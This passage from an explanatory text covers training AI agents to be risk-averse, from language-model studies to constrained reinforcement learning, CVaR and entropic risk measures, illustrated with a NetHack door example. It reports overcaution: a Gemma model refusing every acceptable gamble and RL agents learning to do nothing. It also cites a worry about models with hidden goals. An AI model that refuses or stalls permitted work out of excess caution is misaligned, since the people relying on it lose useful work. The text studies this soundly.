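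Companies could safely train a system to be cautious only with small gambles, but they would need it to stay cautious when the stakes are enormous. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues, 2026) tests whether caution carries over from low to high stakes in Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Before training, the model chose the safe option in about 2% of questions with astronomical stakes. Training on worked examples with low stakes raised this to about 70%. Training on pairs of better and worse answers raised it to 52%, and adjusting the model's internal activity to 39%. So the caution carried over in part, but even the most effective method left the model failing to choose the safe option in about 30% of these questions.

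The training and test questions had much the same format, so the models could have learned just to answer questions in that format cautiously. Dhoot and colleagues tested for this by changing the format. They removed the list of options, replaced numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", made the decision part of a larger task, or had the model act through a software tool. They compared models trained by the methods of Zhang and colleagues with models trained on a description of a risk-averse character. The character-based training used open-ended situations and never included the test format.

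On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time in the new formats, compared with 46% to 57% for the versions trained on gambles. Without a list of options, the gamble-trained versions often reused the answer template from their training and staked the whole budget on the gamble, which is what we would expect from a habit. But the comparison favours character training, because it uses the best of twelve versions for each model. On two Gemma models, the versions trained on gambles did as well as the character-trained ones or better.

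Where the training worked, the models also agreed more with risk-averse statements about themselves and less with risk-seeking ones. In the Gemma models, caution carried over strongly from money to computing time, but only weakly to a user's money. This weak transfer may be partly intended, because under the character description, the model should follow the user's own attitude to risk. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, an unintended effect.

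Another reason to want risk-averse AI systems is that most people are risk-averse, so an agent that manages a cautious person's savings should perhaps be cautious too. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) finds this intuitive but not clearly correct, because the right attitude depends on the relationship between the agent and its user. In some other work, "risk-averse" has yet another meaning. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses methods that make rare but harmful outputs less likely, which doesn't require the model to be cautious about money or power.

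In the LessWrong discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, one commenter worries that a system with hidden goals could generalise its caution too far and refuse to make deals with humans. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion, a co-author is unsure whether training could make superintelligent systems reliably risk-averse in situations far from their training, but thinks the chance is high enough to justify trying. Excessive caution has already appeared on a small scale. When Dhoot and colleagues offered their larger Gemma model gambles that it should only just have accepted, it refused every one without calculating.

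## Changing how much risk an agent takes

When Dhoot and colleagues trained models to be more cautious, one of them refused gambles it should have taken. A designer who wants the NetHack agents to kick less could likewise make them too cautious. The simplest way to reduce kicking is to subtract points when the hero gets hurt. The designer could also set a limit on harm and let the algorithm find the penalty that keeps the agent within it, or change how the agent values uncertain returns.

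### Charging for lost health

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a small survival game whose reward includes such a penalty. The agent gains 1 point the first time it reaches each of 22 achievements in an episode. It loses 0.1 points for every health point lost and gains 0.1 for every health point regained, and *CrafterDojo* (2025) gives the same figures. There is no separate penalty for death, because a dying player has already lost its health.

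The charge is smaller than it looks because recovery refunds it. A player can have at most 9 health points. If it starts with all of them, its health rewards over an episode add up to

0.1 × (health at the end − 9)

whatever happens in between. A player who loses 5 health points to a zombie and recovers them breaks even, apart from discounting. Dying costs 0.9 points in total, less than a single achievement is worth. An agent with one achievement within reach and no prospect of another should therefore accept certain death to get it.

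Hafner trained an agent called DreamerV2 on Crafter for 50 million steps. It learned to dodge arrows, block them with stones and hide in caves from the zombies that come at night. Sometimes it dug its own cave and closed the entrance. It is unclear whether the penalty for lost health led to this behavior, because Hafner did not train an agent without the penalty, and a dead player can't reach further achievements. Agents that received no reward from the game, only a bonus for exploring, drank water in about half of their episodes, compared with 9% for random play. Drinking is much simpler than building a shelter, and these agents may have done it partly because it was new. Still, an agent can clearly learn some of what keeps it alive without being penalized for injuries.

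A penalty for each health point lost is the right choice when the designer knows how much an injury matters compared with success, for instance because a damaged robot has a repair bill. In NetHack, this penalty can protect a healthy hero but not a nearly dead one. The healthy hero in the earlier example loses 0.83 health points per door on average, so kicking is worthwhile up to a penalty of about 60 points per health point. A hero with 3 health points is about 50 times as likely to die, but it loses only 0.55 health points on average because it has so few to lose, so kicking is worthwhile up to a penalty of about 70. At a penalty of 65, the agent would therefore leave the door alone when the hero is healthy and kick it when the hero is nearly dead.

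As in the coin game, the cause is that losses stop counting when the budget runs out. In NetHack, the designer can solve the problem with a separate deduction for death, as long as reward clipping doesn't shrink it too much. A deduction doesn't work when the reward is the budget, so Jarne Ornia and colleagues suggest rewarding a safer alternative. Their AI assistant, with 10 points of goodwill and one round left, expects 9 points from giving a very detailed answer and 1 point from asking for more detail. A heavier penalty for a very dissatisfied user doesn't change its choice. But if the designer adds more than 8 points to the neutral reaction that follows a request for detail, the assistant will ask.

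This method works only if the agent has an alternative whose possible outcomes don't overlap with those of the dangerous action. It can also backfire. If a designer rewarded the NetHack agent for every search, the agent could search the same wall until time ran out. Rewarding only searches that reveal a door would avoid this.

### When the price is too high

If the penalty for harm is too small, the agent goes on as before, and if it is too large, the agent may stop doing anything useful. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) tested this kind of penalty in tasks built on the shooting game Doom. In one task, Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and has to avoid poisonous ones. On the hardest level, an agent that ignored harm earned 53.16 points of reward and did 68.27 points of harm. An agent that had the harm subtracted from its reward learned to collect practically nothing,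 earning 0.01 and doing 0.02 points of harm. On the easiest level, the same method produced a working agent, with a reward of 28.21 and harm of 6.75.

Beginners are especially likely to give up, because they do more harm than skilled agents and gain less from it. The beginner at the locked door kicks in random directions, so only one kick in eight hits the door and one in 20 opens it. Before the door opens, the beginner hits the wall five times and loses 15 health points, assuming the hero has health to spare. The open door adds only 1 point to its average return, because it can't yet find the stairs. Any penalty above 0.07 points per health point lost makes kicking a bad choice for this beginner, while the skilled agent should still kick at penalties up to 60. A penalty of 10 would hardly affect a skilled agent, but it could prevent an agent from ever becoming skilled. The penalties in Pitfall!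 may have had the same effect.

The designer can recognise this failure because reward and harm both fall to almost nothing and episodes run out of time. One remedy is to start with a price of zero and raise it once the agent can do the task. Another is to begin with easier levels. Tomilin and colleagues trained one agent on all three levels of Remedy Rush in turn and another only on the hardest, for 300 million steps each. On the hardest level, the first earned 18.82 and the second 6.65. (Both worked under a limit on harm instead of a fixed price.)

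A penalty that suits one task may also be wrong for another. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports tests of fixed penalties in five environments. The highest tested penalty at which agents kept at least three quarters of their return was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two.

### Setting a limit on harm

Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer say how much harm is acceptable without saying what it is worth. The agent maximises its expected return on the condition that

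expected harm per episode ≤ d

where d is the limit. The usual method turns the limit back into a price, called a Lagrange multiplier and written λ. The agent maximises

return − λ × harm

and the algorithm adjusts the price as training goes on:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

C is the average harm the agent currently does, and η sets how fast the penalty weight changes. The weight rises when harm is above the limit and falls when harm is below it. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such agents usually learn two sets of value estimates, one for future reward and one for future harm.

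Suppose the hero starts equally often in three kinds of room, each with a locked door. If he gets through the door, his chance of success is 80%. Otherwise it is 0% in the first kind of room, 30% in the second and 70% in the third. He loses an average of 0.83 health points kicking the door open, so kicking is worthwhile if the penalty per health point lost is at most 96 points in the first kind, 60 in the second and 12 in the third. The designer limits the loss to 0.5 health points per episode.

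At a price of zero, the agent kicks every door and exceeds the limit. With η = 10, four updates raise the price to 13.3, and the agent stops kicking where it has the 70% alternative. Average harm falls to 0.56, which is still too much, so the price creeps up for another 84 updates until it reaches 60. Just above 60, the agent would kick only in sealed rooms and do 0.28 points of harm, and the price would fall again. To use exactly the harm allowed, the agent should always kick in sealed rooms, kick in 80% of the rooms with the 30% alternative, and never kick in the rest. (The example assumes that the agent adapts fully to each price before the next update.)

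Under the limit, the agent therefore uses its kicks in the rooms where they help most, and the designer doesn't have to work out the penalty. But because the limit applies only to the average, it still permits a dangerous kick in a sealed room.

### A benchmark result

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, compared several such methods on simulated robots. In Point Goal, a small ball-shaped robot earns reward by reaching goals in an arena with hazardous areas. In Point Push, it has to push a block to the goals. The limit on harm was 25 per episode, and each method had 500 million steps of training, repeated ten times. These are the averages on the easiest level:

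| Method | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: harm | Point Push: reward | Point Push: harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm ignored | 36.6 | 100.4 | 64.5 | 227.7 |
| Fixed price | 27.1 | 10.2 | 26.9 | 150.8 |
| Multiplier | 34.3 | 24.9 | 26.6 | 17.6 |

The fixed penalty was the same in both tasks. It made the robot more careful than necessary in Point Goal, but in Point Push the robot still did six times the permitted harm. The multiplier kept harm within the limit in both tasks, and in Point Goal it cut harm by three quarters while keeping 94% of the reward. Across eight tasks with three levels each, harm stayed within the limit in 23 of 24 cases with the multiplier and exceeded it by 0.3 in the other. With the fixed penalty, harm stayed within the limit in half of the cases.

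The multiplier often achieved this with a large loss of reward. On the hardest level of Point Goal, the multiplier agent earned only 7.0, while an agent trained with P3O, another method for enforcing limits, earned 56.0 and also stayed below the limit of 25. The limit itself therefore didn't require such a low reward. In the hardest version of another task, where a six-legged robot had to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground, the multiplier agent earned 0.0 with 1.4 points of harm. An agent trained under a limit can therefore also learn to do nothing, since doing nothing usually meets the limit.

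### Harm during training and afterwards

In the three-room example, the agent exceeds the limit throughout the first 88 updates, although it would pass a test at the end of training. Tomilin and colleagues measured such violations by averaging how far each method went over the limit during training. In a task where a simulated humanoid must run without breaking a speed limit, three of the four methods they tracked exceeded the permitted harm during training, but all four were within it at the end. For one of the three, the average excess was larger than the permitted harm itself.

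Much of this harm is hard to avoid if the agent has to find out for itself what is dangerous. In Remedy Rush, an agent under a limit first moved at random, then collected items greedily, then hardly moved at all, and finally learned to collect many items with little harm. In NetHack, harm during training wastes only computing time, so the designer can ignore it. Someone training a real robot can't ignore it and should do as much of the training as possible in simulation.

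### Problems with the multiplier

The multiplier that sets the penalty for harm can swing instead of settling. According to *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this happens because, for an agent with fixed behaviour, the best multiplier is zero when harm is below the limit and the highest permitted value when harm is above it. Small update steps soften these jumps but leave the agent above the limit for longer. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds that a very large multiplier can destabilise learning.

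A designer can usually spot these problems by plotting how the multiplier changes during training. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (2025) reports a case where slow updates produced an unsafe policy, while faster ones made training unstable and the multiplier kept growing. A multiplier that keeps growing can also mean that the agent cannot meet the limit. Regular swings around one value suggest that the steps are too large. Some versions of the method also react to how fast harm is changing, and one of these overshot less in the CRAX tests.

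Limiting average harm can still leave rare episodes that are very harmful. In one task in *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car has to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. An ordinary agent did 19.88 points of harm per episode on average, and one episode in a hundred exceeded 68. With a multiplier, the average fell to 13.72, but one episode in a hundred exceeded 83. *SHAPO* (2026) also reports methods that lower average harm but leave some very harmful episodes.

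Researchers have also begun to use limits for larger models. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses a variant of GRPO with such a limit to train models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. It argues that under a fixed penalty, a very successful attempt can still score well even if it does more harm than the designer allows.

### Conditional value at risk

If rare disasters are the main worry, the designer can train the agent on its worst episodes. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst share α of episodes. With α = 10%, training aims to raise the average return of the worst tenth of episodes, regardless of the rest. In the car task from *Saute RL*, a method based on CVaR reduced average harm to 1.02 and the 99th percentile of harm to 39. The average reward fell only from 2.96 to 2.72.

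In the staircase task, the same change would help little. The monk failed to reach the stairs in about 23% of its episodes, so the worst tenth of its episodes earned practically nothing. If a better policy cut the failures to 15%, the worst tenth would still earn practically nothing, and the agent would have no reason to prefer that policy. With α = 50%, CVaR is 60 points for an action that succeeds 80% of the time and 40 points for one that succeeds 70% of the time, so the agent would choose as it did before.

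*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls the agent's failure to learn in such cases "blindness to success" and shows that the chance of escaping it shrinks exponentially as the share of equally bad episodes grows beyond α. An agent with this problem has a policy that stops changing even though some episodes go well. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that the method also throws away most of the agent's experience, nine episodes out of ten when α = 10%.

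Failed episodes differ in score only by the tiny deduction for wasted actions, which probably applies to kicks too. An agent trained on its worst tenth of episodes might therefore kick less just to avoid this deduction, and a designer could mistake this for caution.

CVaR can also produce plans that the agent would later abandon. Suppose a hero has an even chance of finding 100 points or reaching a choice between a certain 10 points and a coin flip for 30 or nothing. With α = 50%, the worst half of the episodes are those that reach the choice. The coin flip averages 15 points there, so the agent initially plans to flip. Once the hero reaches the choice, the worst half of the flip's outcomes score 0, so the agent now prefers the certain 10. Coache and Jaimungal (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures*, avoid such reversals by reassessing risk at every step instead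 of assessing it once for the whole episode.

### The entropic certainty equivalent

Instead of looking only at the worst outcomes, a designer can give every outcome a weight that depends on how good it is. The entropic certainty equivalent of a return X is

(1/β) ln E[exp(βX)]

This is the certainty equivalent from the previous section, with β = −α, where α is the coefficient of risk aversion. For an even chance of 0 or 1, it is 0.38 at β = −1, approaches 0.50 as β approaches 0, and is 0.62 at β = 1. At very negative or very positive values of β, only the worst or the best possible outcome counts. For a small β, the result is close to the average plus β/2 times the variance, as in the earlier formula for a single payment. This gives 0.375 for the same gamble at β = −1. (Shen and colleagues print this approximation without the 2, which would give 0.25.)

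This is difficult to learn from experience because the logarithm is outside the average. An agent can update an ordinary average a little after each result, but the same trick doesn't give the right answer here. Delétang and colleagues found a simple rule that works in an important special case. If v is the current estimate, x the new result and δ = x − v the surprise, the rule is

v ← v + 2α σ(βδ) δ

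Here α is the learning rate, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. At β = 0, the factor 2σ is always 1, which gives the ordinary rule. At β = −1, a result 1 point better than expected counts 0.54 times as much as usual and one 1 point worse counts 1.46 times as much, so the estimate settles below the average.

Delétang and colleagues prove that the rule settles at exactly the entropic value if the results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). For other distributions, it can settle far from that value. With the even chance of 0 or 1, it settles at 0.37 instead of 0.38 for β = −1, but at 0.04 instead of 0.17 for β = −4. A designer should therefore use β to make the agent more or less cautious, and measure the resulting risk premium.

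The rule builds on a similar formula that Rescorla and Wagner used in 1972 to describe how animals learn from surprises. Their formula includes a factor of 0 or 1 that marks whether a stimulus is present, which Delétang and colleagues replaced with the smooth curve. The rule also resembles one that Mihatsch and Neuneier proposed in 2002, which multiplies good surprises by 1 − κ and bad ones by 1 + κ. With κ = 0.24, that earlier rule also gives the even chance of 0 or 1 a value of 0.38.

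Under Mihatsch and Neuneier's rule, the agent values such a gamble at 24% below its average, whether the prize is 1 point or 100. Under the newer rule, this percentage grows with the stakes. Shen and colleagues showed that the older rule and the entropic formula both belong to a family in which the agent applies a utility function to each surprise. Other members of the family treat gains and losses differently, as people often do.

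An agent that is too cautious can fail to reach its goal. In the windy grid of Delétang and colleagues, the agent earned 1 point for reaching a reward pill and lost 1 for each step in the water. The most cautious agent spent the least time in the water, but it sometimes failed to reach the pill within the 25 steps allowed. The risk-neutral agent had the highest average return.

### What the new attitude does at the locked door

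Changing β has almost no effect in the staircase task unless the designer adds a penalty for death, because the agent otherwise gets either 100 points or nothing. With the penalty, the effect is large. The table shows the break-even risk for a hero with a 30% chance of success without going through the door and an 80% chance beyond it. The values of β are per 100 points, and the figures ignore clipping.

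| Attitude | No penalty for death | Penalty of 100 | Penalty of 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse (β = −1) | 62.5% | 14.2% | 0.004% |
| Risk-neutral | 62.5% | 27.8% | 5.1% |
| Risk-seeking (β = 1) | 62.5% | 42.8% | 36.2% |

The hero with 3 health points has a 15% chance of dying before the door opens. With a penalty of 100, the risk-neutral agent should kick and the risk-averse agent should only just refuse. An agent using CVaR would be stricter still. With the same penalty and α = 10%, it would refuse even when the hero is healthy and has a 0.3% risk of death, because the worst tenth of episodes average −3 points if it kicks and 0 if it stays. CVaR ignores the fact that kicking raises the chance of success from 30% to 80%.

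It therefore makes sense to change an agent's attitude to the spread of returns only if the task has at least three levels of return and the spread itself matters, for instance because a single very bad episode could ruin the owner. If the problem is that deaths are too frequent, a penalty for death or a limit on deaths is easier to set and check.

### The case for leaving the kicking alone

An agent that is too cautious may fail at its task. Suppose that, to reduce deaths, the designer combines the penalty of 900 with β = −1, then puts a healthy hero in a sealed room. The agent should accept a risk of death of at most 0.006%, but kicking the door open carries a risk of 0.3%. The hero therefore stays in the room until time runs out, and the agent fails in every such room.

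The deaths of simulated heroes harm nobody, and the reward depends only on reaching the stairs, so a good player of this task should kick the door. The designer has a reason to intervene if the deaths waste too much training time, or if the agent will later work where injuries matter.

Even then, making the agent more skilful may be better than making it more cautious. If it hit the wall with one kick in 100 instead of one in ten, the risk for the hero with 3 health points would fall from 15% to 1.5%. The designer could also give the agent a safer way through the door, such as a key and the action to use it. With the key, the injured hero would reach the stairs 80% of the time, compared with 68% if it had to kick, so the agent would have a good reason to stop kicking even without a penalty for death.
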